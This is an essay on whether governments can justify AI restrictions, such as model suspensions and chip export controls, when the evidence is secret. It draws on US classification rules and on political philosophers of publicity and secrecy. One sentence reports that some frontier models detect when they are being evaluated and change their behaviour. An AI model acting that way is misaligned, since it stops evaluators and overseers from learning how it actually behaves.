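# Justifying AI restrictions to the public when the evidence is secret

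## What is kept secret when an AI measure rests on secret evidence?

Suppose a government suspends an AI model that several million people use. Officials say they have seen evidence of a grave threat but will say nothing more.

Governments have long restricted technologies on evidence they do not publish, and they may now do the same with AI when they suspend a model, block a chip export or stop a line of research. The evidence is sometimes intelligence and sometimes technical detail that would help a reader cause the harm officials want to prevent. Either way, the companies and citizens bound by the measure cannot check the reasons for it.

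*Public justification* means giving those bound by a measure reasons and evidence that they can examine and dispute. A *threat assessment* is an official judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is, with the evidence behind it. The officials in the example have a threat assessment, or say they do, but have offered almost no public justification. According to an essay in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, this matters in the United States because Congress has few staff and limited expertise, and the courts largely defer. Outsiders therefore find it hard to confirm that the executive is meeting its duty to justify its decisions.

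A case similar to the example happened in June 2026. The AI company Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them, citing national security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Less than three weeks later, the government was ready to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The invented example is simpler and easier to analyze.

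### How the United States classifies information

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but Presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The executive branch, which holds most of the secrets, therefore also writes most of the rules for keeping them. President Obama signed order 13526 in December 2009. It was still in use in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, issued a notice applying the order's deadlines, *Agencies Eligible to Receive Referrals from Automatic Declassification* (2026).

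The order, as given on the Obama White House's page *21st Century Government*, lets an authorised official classify information only under three conditions. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must belong to one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level of classification depends on the severity of that damage, with Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

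In fiscal year 2024, 1,661 officials had the authority to make such first decisions, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Far more people classify second-hand, because most clearance holders may restate classified material in a new document and copy its marking.

To read any of the secret evidence, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The last condition excludes the public, because under the order the executive branch must determine that the person requires the information for an authorised governmental function. A citizen who wants to judge whether a suspension was wise has no such function, however trustworthy they are. The engineer who built the suspended model may have none either, although an agency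 head can make an exception in an emergency involving an imminent threat to life.

Information can be declassified by the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or people the agency head appoints. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources and methods. When officials classify information, they must set a date for the classification to expire. By default this is ten years away, and the maximum is twenty-five, though exemptions can last much longer. One clause bears directly on the example. It allows an agency head, in exceptional cases, to release information that still deserves protection when the public interest outweighs the damage. The clause leaves that choice to official discretion and gives nobody a right to challenge it in court.

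The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, or when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. But in a letter to the President dated 7 August 2025, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office wrote that "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" erode public trust and put national security at risk. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the fact that interviews and an intelligence summary from the 9/11 Commission are still secret after more than two decades, against the commission's wishes.

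Nobody has a good measure of how much information is overclassified. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* gives one reason, which is that overclassification has no generally accepted definition, so inspectors count procedural faults instead. The oversight office found errors in 34% of the 161 documents it inspected in fiscal 2024. The most common was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the content deserved protection.

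Appeals are somewhat better evidence. In the same year, the government's appeals panel reviewed 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 20 entirely and 6 in part, and upheld the agencies on 7. These were old papers, including a set on American involvement in Laos in 1961, and someone had cared enough to appeal for their release, so the proportion does not represent the whole system. Some may also have deserved their secrecy when they were new. Still, the results make a classification stamp rather weak evidence that publication would do harm today. The panel is also slow. It decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 on administrative grounds and had about 1,200 waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would take about twenty years, even if no new appeals came in.

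Some nuclear information, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who wrote it or where. The Atomic Energy Act calls it *Restricted Data* and defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy (CIA, *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, 1982). The encyclopedia article *Born secret* describes this doctrine as unique in American law. It dates from the wartime atomic bomb project. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic-energy information in that project was "born classified", and officials gave little thought to principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over.

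Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, Restricted Data stays secret until officials determine that they can publish it "without undue risk to the common defense and security". An official must act to make nuclear data public, whereas under the executive order an official must act to make information secret. The doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests, because the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine personally and in writing whether information that private people generated without a government contract is Restricted Data.

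Neither scheme fits AI well. Restricted Data is a category for nuclear information, and the executive order covers only information that the government produced, commissioned, owns or controls. A company that discovers on its own computers that its model can plan an attack may therefore have a dangerous secret that is not classified.

### Three reasons for withholding evidence

Imagine that the file behind the suspension contains three documents. The first is an intercepted message in which a foreign group discusses using the model against a power grid. The second is a transcript of the prompts that got the model to produce a working attack. The third is the company's confidential description of its safeguards. Officials might refuse to publish any of them, but they would need a different reason for each.

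Officials who withhold the intercept would be protecting *sources and methods*, the people, devices and techniques by which an agency obtains intelligence. Only the government or an ally holds this kind of evidence, and no outside expert, however clever, can rediscover an intercept. The reason for secrecy lasts as long as the source could suffer or the method still works, and the executive order lets agencies keep a human source's identity secret even after fifty years. Officials can often reveal what they learned without revealing how they learned it, for example by announcing that a foreign group planned to use the model against a grid. The public then has the claim without the main reason to believe it. Officials cannot safely reveal even the claim if so few people knew of the plan that announcing it would expose the source.

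The transcript is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information, whether or not any government has classified it. Deleting the writer's name would not help, because the danger is in the content. The company, a university laboratory or a hobbyist might hold a copy. How long the reason for secrecy lasts depends on the defence. If the grid's operators can repair the weakness, it may lapse within weeks. For key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, the order allows secrecy past fifty years.

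A competent outsider with access to the model could well find the same prompts, which limits what secrecy can achieve but lets people outside government test the claim. An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required officials to consider whether nuclear information was so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. An outsider who finds the secret should not expect officials to confirm it, though. The current nuclear rules in the eCFR forbid people with access to secret information from confirming its accuracy when it appears in the open literature, because confirmation would show readers which published claims to trust.

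The safeguards document is a company secret, and the government has a copy. The reason for secrecy lasts only while rivals could profit from reading the document, and their engineers may work out much of it anyway. Officials are not supposed to classify such material merely to shield a business from competition. They have a separate label, controlled unclassified information, which the Information Security Oversight Office describes as covering proprietary business interests, among other things. The company can waive this protection, and in the example it might be eager to if the document showed that the safeguards worked. An official who still withheld the document after that would need one of the other two reasons.

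If officials say only "national security", the public has to guess which of these applies. But if the evidence is classified, an official should at some point have written down at least a category. The order requires whoever first classifies information to give a short reason that cites the relevant category, unless the reason would reveal a secret. Later documents that restate the information need not repeat the reason, so officials may have to go back to the original decision to find it. Publishing the category would often do little harm.

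### Five layers of a measure

A restriction has five layers, including the evidence for it, and officials can decide separately whether to publish or withhold each one.

| Layer | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The measure itself | What it forbids, to whom and for how long | The company must switch the model off for all users |
| Its legal authority | The law under which officials act | A statute on exports or emergencies |
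| The standard applied | The level of danger that warrants the measure | The model gives much more help with attacking a power grid than tools already on sale |
| The finding | The official conclusion that this case meets the standard | An agency concludes that the model crosses that line |
| The underlying evidence | The material that supports the finding | The intercept, the transcript and the company document |

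A threat assessment covers the last two rows. The executive order already encourages officials to split documents along these lines. When only a small part of a document is secret, they should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable and leave the rest open. In the example, officials have published the measure and a fragment of the finding.

The measure is public because users noticed it, and that is enough for citizens to question it. They can ask why the suspension covers everyone when the threat may be foreign, whether the company could have disabled one function of the model instead, who pays for the disruption, and when it ends. If officials had privately ordered the company to restrict an obscure customer, citizens would not have known to ask even these questions.

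Officials have not said what legal authority they are relying on, and it is hard to see a good reason for that. Citing a statute would not help anyone attack a power grid, and it would rarely reveal an intelligence source. A lawyer who knew which statute it was could argue, without relying on any secret fact, that a law on exports does not cover a service inside the country, or that officials skipped a step the law requires.

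"Grave threat" is too vague to count as a standard. If officials adopted the wording in the table, people could object that the line is too low, that an ordinary search engine crosses it, or that a rival's model crosses it too but remains on sale. Officials have good reason to withhold part of this layer, since a developer who knows the exact test can train a model to pass it, and an attacker may learn what the test misses. These are much stronger reasons to hide the test questions than to hide the level of danger the test is supposed to detect. American policy has already made some of this layer secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities.

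A statement that someone has seen evidence of a threat is not a finding about this model. A usable finding would name the agency, give a date and a degree of confidence, and be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, if the agency said that no other available model could produce the attack, researchers could show that it was mistaken by getting the same attack from a free model, without seeing the secret evidence. Waiting to see whether an attack happens is a poorer check, because the absence of one could mean either that the threat wasn't real or that the suspension worked.

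Secrecy hinders critics most when it covers the evidence itself. Outsiders cannot object that a translator misread the intercept, or that the tester who made the transcript had switched the safeguards off. Researchers might try to reproduce the transcript, but the suspension has removed their access to the model they would need. They could not reproduce the intercept in any case, and citizens can still dispute only who else should be allowed to read it.

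## Can a restriction be legitimate if citizens cannot see the evidence?

A restriction is legitimate if the officials who impose it have the right to do so, which gives people a reason to obey even if they think it is a mistake. A legitimate restriction can in fact be a mistake, even when officials have explained it in full. The suspension of the AI model might also prevent a blackout and still be illegitimate, for instance if no law gave the agency power over the company. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether officials can have this right while they keep the evidence secret. Much of the disagreement is about how much citizens must be able to see, and whether someone else may examine the evidence for them.

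### Publicity as a condition of justice

The classic argument against official secrecy is in Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity*, 2005). A maxim is the principle on which somebody acts. Suppose officials' real principle is to suspend a model whenever its maker criticises the government. Announcing this would provoke so much opposition that the policy would collapse, so they talk about national security instead. For Kant, the need to hide the principle is a sign that it is unjust.

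Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, not to the evidence for it. The principle only has to be one that could survive publication before an ideal, rational public, so officials can pass the test without publishing anything. For example, "Suspend a model that would help with a serious attack, and withhold any evidence that would help the attackers" passes easily. The test therefore gives citizens no right to see the evidence behind a restriction.

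A familiar objection to Kant's publicity test concerns police raids. If the police announce that they will raid a gang on Tuesday, the gang will leave on Monday, yet the raid is not unjust. Kant's defenders can restate the principle behind the raid as "raid gangs without warning", which passes the test. But almost any principle passes if it is stated generally enough, and Kant gave no rule for choosing the level of generality. His examples also favour the powerful, because a government that can crush all opposition has no need to hide its plans. The philosopher David Luban suggests counting opposition against a principle only when the opposition has some moral justification. This excludes the gang's opposition but includes that of citizens who object to punishing a critic. The test then gives the right answer about the raid, but we have to know which opposition is justified before we can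 apply it. Luban also defends actual publicity on practical grounds, because officials who expect to be exposed are more likely to choose policies that could withstand exposure.

In his account of public reason, the liberal philosopher John Rawls argued that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. One argument for this requirement, based on autonomy, is that each citizen has a strong interest in understanding and accepting the justification for the constraints she lives under.

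Rawls was mainly worried about reasons that depend on a particular religion or view of the good life. "This model would help someone black out a city" is a reason that people of any religion can accept, even when the evidence is secret, but citizens cannot tell whether it is true. Rawls also wanted public arguments to rest on facts that are widely accepted or available to citizens generally, and a secret intercept is neither. But his followers disagree about whether his demands cover every political decision or only constitutional essentials, so it is unclear whether they would apply to suspending one product.

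In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that officials should publish their reasons and also the information citizens need to assess them. The best argument for this is that threat assessments contain value judgements. Mokrosinska makes this point in *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022) about the National Security Agency surveillance programmes that former contractor Edward Snowden revealed. The programmes relied on assumptions about how great the danger was and how much privacy people should give up for safety. Reasonable people disagree about both, but secrecy prevented public debate. Similarly, an intelligence officer knows far more than a voter about the intercept, but has no better claim to decide how large a risk of a blackout justifies taking an AI tool away from several million people.

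Even when the evidence is published, though, citizens may not be able to assess it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a Rawlsian standard of legitimacy to six existing arrangements for governing AI. They range from COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, to frontier models, some of which detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. COMPAS's method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could check it if the company published it. Someone who read the whole transcript from the grid test, by contrast, might still not know how the model behaves outside tests. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, citizens would learn less from published evidence as models improve and would depend more on whoever can test the models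 properly.

### Rules for secrecy that the public has approved

Thompson (1999) wrote in *Democratic Secrecy* that "some democratic policies require secrecy" because officials could not carry them out as effectively, or at all, in public. He proposed *second-order publicity*, under which the secrets stay hidden but the rules for keeping them are debated and decided in public. Officials must admit that they are withholding something and say what kind of reason they have. Thompson and Gutmann had already argued that a policy's need for secrecy justifies the secrecy only if citizens can also debate whether the need is real.

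In the example, the legislature might pass a law that lets officials withhold evidence for a suspension only if publishing it would expose a source or give readers a working attack. Citizens can debate this law without seeing any secret, much as they can support police raids without knowing the dates. Thompson wanted to rule out the kind of secrecy defended by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Under Thompson's scheme, anyone who dislikes the opinion can vote against it. The American system only partly fits this scheme, because anyone can read the executive order on classification, but a President wrote it rather than the legislature.

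Suppose officials withhold the transcript under the new law. They may be doing so because it contains a working attack, or because it shows that the tester had switched the safeguards off, which embarrasses them. Voters approved secrecy only for the first reason, but they cannot tell which reason applies.

Britain's freedom of information act allowed ministers to veto a disclosure in "exceptional circumstances". In 2012 the government used the veto to withhold minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings at which ministers discussed military action in Iraq. Mokrosinska recounts that the Information Commissioner, who oversees the act, warned that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional. Although the rule and each use of it were public, citizens could not check whether the minutes deserved protection, and the exception risked covering the cases they cared about most.

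It is hard to know how often officials break or stretch such rules. The WikiLeaks and Snowden disclosures made public a great deal that the government had said it must keep secret. The legal scholar Mark Fenster used them to test the government's claims and concluded that the results did not support those claims. Leaked files are not a random sample, and neither are the old documents on which the American appeals panel mostly overruled the agencies. But both give voters reason to doubt that officials follow the rules as closely as they say.

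Thompson himself acknowledged that citizens may learn too little under such a scheme for their approval to be valid. A defender could reply that voters never personally verify most of what governments do and rely on auditors instead. The law could require an independent body to inspect a random sample of withheld files and publish the share that broke the rules. That would help a lot, but the legitimacy of the secrecy would then depend on the auditors as well as on the vote. Second-order publicity is therefore not enough by itself, because citizens learn only the rules for secrecy and need some other way to find out what officials are hiding.

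### Reasons that only insiders read

In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), University of Virginia law professor Deeks asks whether officials behave better when they must justify a decision to other insiders than when they need not justify it to anyone. She accepts that public reasons are almost always preferable, but claims that secret reasons are much better than none.

She describes several ways in which giving reasons inside government affects decisions. An official who has to write a memorandum on why the model should be suspended must collect arguments and show them to other agencies. Someone in the energy department may know that the grid's operators have already repaired the weakness. The memorandum also constrains later decisions. If the same official wants to leave a rival's equally capable model on sale, colleagues who read the first memorandum will expect an explanation. Subordinates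 carry out a decision more willingly if they understand it, and can delay or leak if they find the reasons poor. Officials who write flimsy justifications also put their careers at risk, because they lose the respect of people they will need later.

Officials may have to justify secret decisions to people outside the government. Foreign allies may refuse to cooperate unless the Americans persuade them, and officials consider how the public would react if it found out. A former CIA lawyer described asking how the American public would view information about a covert programme if it leaked, and called this "the Washington Post test". Putting reasons in writing also creates a document that someone can request years later. The Obama administration's rules for targeted killing were top secret until a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit forced their release.

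Deeks adds that experts sometimes deliberate better in private. Research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers some support for this. They found that experts are less likely to voice dissent when their discussions will be published.

Insiders who review secret reasons may think alike and be eager to act. Officials relied for several years on secret Justice Department memoranda that approved harsh interrogation techniques, and the insiders who read them were a poor substitute for the public. Giving a reason can also be a formality, since someone who classifies a document can meet the requirement by citing something as short as "section 1.4(b)" of the executive order. Deeks concedes all this, and also that talk of rigorous internal debate may give the public false comfort. Some of her evidence that officials take giving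 reasons seriously comes from people who served in the administrations concerned, and the public cannot check what they say.

Deeks answers that secret reasons matter most where other checks are missing. Someone will sue an agency that publishes a rule without giving reasons, but nobody outside will notice if a President makes a secret decision without them. This is a good argument for requiring the memorandum, but a weaker one for treating the suspension as legitimate to a company that cannot read the memorandum. Deeks also acknowledges that people disagree about how far the public will trust a process it cannot see.

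AI may make the memorandum less useful. In a Just Security essay previewing her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks points out that security agencies increasingly use AI systems whose reasoning their own staff cannot follow. If such a system had flagged the intercept as a threat, the officials might be unable to explain the judgement even to each other. She therefore wants Congress to pass a statute on high-risk security uses of AI, modelled on the law for covert action. She also looks for extra critics among allies, state governments and technology companies, which often have expertise or access that the federal government needs. The company in the example understands its model better than the officials do, so its criticism would be well informed, though hardly neutral.

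### Overseers who depend on the people they oversee

Most proposals for checking secret decisions give the evidence to someone the public is supposed to trust, usually a legislator or a judge. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), doubts that this can fully work. Legislators and judges usually lack the relevant information and are poorly placed to judge how much harm its release would do, so they tend to defer to the executive. Giving them the whole file solves this problem, but then they have to keep the secret too. If a committee reads the intercept and announces that the suspension was justified, citizens cannot tell whether its members examined the evidence carefully or went along with the officials who supplied it.

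Sagar argues that, in practice, abuses more often come to light through unauthorized disclosures. He concludes that the public should tolerate leaks because they do not depend on the executive's consent and are therefore a credible check. In *Live and Let Leak*, a review of Sagar's book, Shafer (2014) writes that the United States kidnapped suspected terrorists, ran secret prisons and tortured prisoners with little or no public input, and that secrecy kept such policies out of substantive debate even when Congress and the courts used their powers.

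Sagar is wary of leakers. Officials who fear retaliation usually leak anonymously, so readers cannot tell a conscientious objector from someone trying to win a bureaucratic fight. Leakers also choose what to release. An official who opposed the suspension might leak a passage from the intercept that raises doubt and leave out the part that resolves it. Manosevitz, in a review of *Secrets and Leaks* published by the CIA, grants that secrecy leaves intelligence programmes open to abuse, but argues that unauthorised disclosures also endanger the security that secrecy is meant to protect. Sagar nonetheless thinks the alternatives are worse, and says readers should treat leaks sceptically and criticise irresponsible journalism.

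This reply is more persuasive for some secrets than for others. A leaker who revealed that the tester had switched the safeguards off would expose a serious fault without helping attackers. But releasing the whole transcript to prove it would make the prompts public, and readers' later scepticism would not undo that. Leaks are also a poor safeguard because they depend on an insider being angry or brave enough, which may have little to do with how bad the decision was.

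Even if Sagar is right, oversight can be useful. An overseer who has independent sources of information, publishes dissents and sometimes rules against the executive gives the public a better basis for judging a restriction than one who only announces agreement. Citizens still have to take part of the overseer's verdict on trust.

### Necessity as an excuse

Officials often defend secrecy by saying that it was necessary. Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, argues that this can at most excuse what they did. She opposes the view that whatever secrecy a democracy needs to survive must itself be democratic, because a democracy that does not survive cannot be accountable to anyone. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld uses this reasoning to defend the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The American public knew nothing about the project, and many of the people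 working on it did not know what they were building.

Her argument starts from the citizen's right to hold officials to account. This right rests on political equality and self-government, and it does not normally disappear whenever breaking it would do some good. Many philosophers think such rights give way once the danger passes a certain threshold, but in practice the state sets that threshold. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials can say that necessity requires a lower threshold, and they can say the same next time. After the attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015, the French government took on emergency powers to search homes and put people under house arrest. It soon used these powers against climate activists around a United Nations summit. She argues that authority requires limits, and that a rule does not limit officials if they can rewrite it whenever they find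 it necessary.

For what remains, she borrows the idea of *vindication* from the philosopher David Owen. Authority must exist before an act and comes from reasons that officials could give in advance. An act is vindicated afterwards if the community, knowing everything, does not regret it, even though the act was wrong and remains so. If the suspension stopped an attack, citizens might be glad that officials broke the rules, but this would not give officials a standing power to do it again.

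One could object that officials must be able to recognise an emergency, so they can write down the criteria for one. Mokrosinska follows the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon in replying that a case covered by a rule is no longer exceptional, and that each rule for spotting exceptions would need a further rule to validate it. This reply is more convincing for a one-off emergency than for AI policy, because a government that tests new models every few months faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. It can say in advance that it will withhold working attack instructions, a criterion that is much harder to stretch than "national security".

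An official who relies on vindication as an excuse also needs the evidence to come out eventually, which governments may not welcome. Citizens cannot decide whether they regret the suspension if they never learn what the intercept said.

Mokrosinska does think some secrecy can be legitimate, but on other grounds. A law binds people, even those who have never read it, because a body with the right to make it did so. A directive with secret content might bind them in the same way. Officials may not use this authority to violate basic rights or the rule of law, and someone must be able to check that they haven't. She thinks this check is possible only if citizens at least know that there is a secret.

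### Deep and shallow secrets

Her last condition uses a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. A secret is *shallow* if the people it is kept from know that something is being withheld, and *deep* if they have no idea. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, develops the distinction for governments. In his example, photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside suspects that they exist.

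Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The secret in the suspension example is fairly shallow, because officials have announced the suspension and admitted that they are withholding evidence. It would be deeper if they had blamed a fault in the company's paperwork, since users would then know about the suspension but be wrong about the reason. A private order to cut off a single customer would be deeper still, because the company would know about it but the public, and perhaps the legislature, would not.

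Deep secrets are harder to justify because nobody can object to them. Citizens and legislators must know that a file exists before they can request it, sue for it or vote against the people withholding it. Scheppele thought deep secrecy would also more often involve bad faith, because officials who conceal that they are keeping a secret may be hiding something embarrassing. On this account, the Manhattan Project had no democratic authority, even if people were later glad of the result.

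However, admitting that a secret exists can sometimes reveal its content or source, so agencies may answer requests for documents by refusing to confirm or deny that they have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even this can be compatible with publicity, provided the public has debated when agencies may give such answers and procedures exist for checking them. The practice is then shallow because the public knows about it, even though the secret about the particular file is deep. Pozen similarly suggests that officials can often make a secret shallower without publishing its contents, for instance by telling more people in other parts of government. That would not satisfy someone who thinks every citizen must be able to assess the evidence, but it makes a foolish decision less likely to go unchallenged.

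### Why secret law is worse than secret evidence

*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) draws a comparison with ordinary policing. People accept that a judge may seal a search warrant so that the suspect does not learn of it in advance, which hides facts about one case. They would not accept a secret law on when the police may search homes, which would hide the limits on what the police may do to anyone.

Citizens who know the statute and the standard behind the suspension can dispute both without seeing the evidence. If the law is also secret, they cannot dispute it, and the company cannot know how to comply. Thompson's solution also fails, because it requires that the public be able to see and approve the rules. There is usually less reason to hide a rule than a piece of evidence.

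The United States nevertheless has a good deal of secret law. The No-Fly List bars people from flying in American airspace, and officials kept secret the basic rules for adding and removing names. Starting in 2006, the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance issued secret interpretations of a public statute, and the NSA relied on them to track telephone calls in bulk. Almost nobody could know what the government took the statute to mean, even though anyone could read it. A government can therefore publish the full text of a law and still keep secret the rule it applies.

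There are also arguments for keeping rules secret. Publishing a rule may show people how to get around it, and publishing the rules for a secret programme might reveal that the programme exists. Even the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who tied law closely to morality, allowed that a legislature might have to hide the details of a law that funded secret military research. According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, he called such secrecy a "grim necessity", a view that now looks quaint because secrecy has become routine. His example is also mild, because a law that funds research does not tell a company what it may sell.

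Manes considers some secret laws worse than others, depending on how strongly they affect people outside government, how far they depart from what those people could have foreseen, how much detail officials have published, how long the secrecy will last and whether the public knows the laws exist. The classified tests that the United States is developing for advanced AI models do fairly well on public awareness, since the executive order announced them, but less well on outside effects if the results determine what happens to a model.

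### Where the positions part

Suppose the officials behind the suspension publish the statute, the standard and a specific finding, under secrecy rules that the legislature has openly debated. Suppose also that other agencies criticise a written justification, an outside inspector reads the three documents, and the law requires their release after five years. Nearly everyone discussed here would prefer this to the bare announcement of a grave threat, but they would still disagree about what it achieves.

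For Gutmann and Thompson, much depends on whether citizens could really debate the need for secrecy using what they had been told. A stricter believer in publicity would say that the company must obey for five years on evidence it cannot dispute, and that a debate about rules does not make up for this. The two sides disagree about whether people can consent in advance to not being shown the reasons for a particular decision. People clearly can in the case of a police raid, where the secrecy ends within hours and a trial follows, but this is less clear for a suspension that could destroy a company before anyone reads the file.

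Deeks and Sagar would also disagree about the inspector. Deeks would expect the officials to reason more carefully because someone will read their work. Sagar would ask who chose the inspector and whether other documents exist besides these three. Their disagreement is partly empirical. If inspectors often find errors and force officials to correct them, Sagar's worry is much weaker. If they almost never do, citizens will not know whether the officials are careful or the inspectors are weak.

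In a final case, the attack was real and the suspension stopped it, but officials ignored the statute and hid what they did. Schoenfeld's reasoning would make their actions legitimate because they protected the country. Mokrosinska would say the actions were wrong and citizens may be glad of them anyway. The difference matters most the next time officials see a threat. On Schoenfeld's view, they may do the same again whenever they judge the danger great enough. On Mokrosinska's, they would again be acting without authority and would have to hope that the public forgives them once it knows the facts.

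## How do export controls restrict technology without public reasons?

American officials can usually block an export legally without explaining the decision to anyone outside the government. Congress gave them this freedom in an open vote. The arrangement partly resembles Thompson's second-order publicity, in which the public debates the rules for secrecy and officials then keep the secrets. But Thompson wanted officials to withhold reasons only when they had something to protect, while export officials may withhold them even if all their evidence has already been published.

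### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The Act covers *dual-use* exports, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, public rules that set out which items need a licence for which countries and buyers. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so Congress has no deadline for reviewing how officials use it.

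Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and explain the final version. If a company sues, a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is inadequate. Businesses ordinarily get reasons from the government through this process. Section 4821 of the export control statute exempts export controls from both the duty to consult and ordinary judicial review. One of the few exceptions concerns civil penalties. A company accused of violating a control can have a hearing on whether it did so, but not on whether the control made sense.

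Companies can still sue on the ground that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute, but they mostly cannot argue that the government's reasons were bad.

The export control law of 1979, available on Justia, demanded a little more of officials. It contained nearly the same exemption, but added a clause on public participation that asked them to propose rules and take comments where practicable. The corresponding section of the 2018 Act instead has the President notify two congressional committees in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*. That duty applies only to changes in the regulations, so it doesn't cover a letter to one company.

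The Act does require public consultation in one area, the control of "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. Several agencies must first identify such a technology through a process that includes a notice and comment period. The next subsection tells the Secretary of Commerce to control these technologies and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". It isn't obvious whether officials may notify people privately in this way before they have begun the public process.

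### Public lists and private letters

When officials distrust a particular foreign buyer, they can add it to the Entity List, a public register of companies, institutes and people who may receive certain American goods only under licence. The Act, as published on govinfo, requires criteria for such lists and an interagency procedure for compiling them. In practice, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury votes on each addition. The regulations require "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe the buyer threatens American security or foreign policy. BIS then publishes the name with a sentence or two of explanation, for instance that the firm bought American parts for a military programme. The listed firm can petition for removal, but it has no right to see the file. The Entity List therefore makes four of the five layers of a measure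 public, though the finding often gives little detail, and keeps the evidence secret.

In an *is-informed letter*, the Commerce Department tells a company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department does not publish the letter. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that officials have used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards public restrictions. The public usually learns of a letter when the recipient must tell its shareholders about a large loss of business.

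The letters may also get less scrutiny inside government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, in which State, Defense and Energy review applications (S&P Global (2026)). Deeks argued that secret reasons are useful because officials think harder when they must persuade colleagues elsewhere in government. An official who sends a letter without consulting other departments loses that benefit as well as the benefit of giving reasons publicly.

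At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies were increasingly issued in private letters to single companies. His complaint has some support. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by one think tank's count. But trade talks with China may explain the gap better than a preference for letters.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

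Officials have publicly explained the export controls on AI chips, but under the same system they have to explain little when they change the policy.

In late August 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia told investors it had received a letter requiring a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk of military use. On 7 October, BIS issued a public rule covering the whole industry. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes the rule's aim as keeping Chinese firms from the chips needed to train and run AI models. In the rule, officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, plan military operations and monitor its own citizens. They also published the technical thresholds, based on a chip's speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips.

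Publishing the standard let companies design chips to avoid it. Nvidia soon made a chip for China, the A800, with a slower connection that fell below the limit. BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023 and then told Nvidia to comply at once, ahead of the rule's effective date. But publication also let critics challenge the rule. Engineers could argue that the limit was in the wrong place, and economists could estimate what it would cost American firms, even though officials withheld whatever intelligence they had on particular Chinese military projects.

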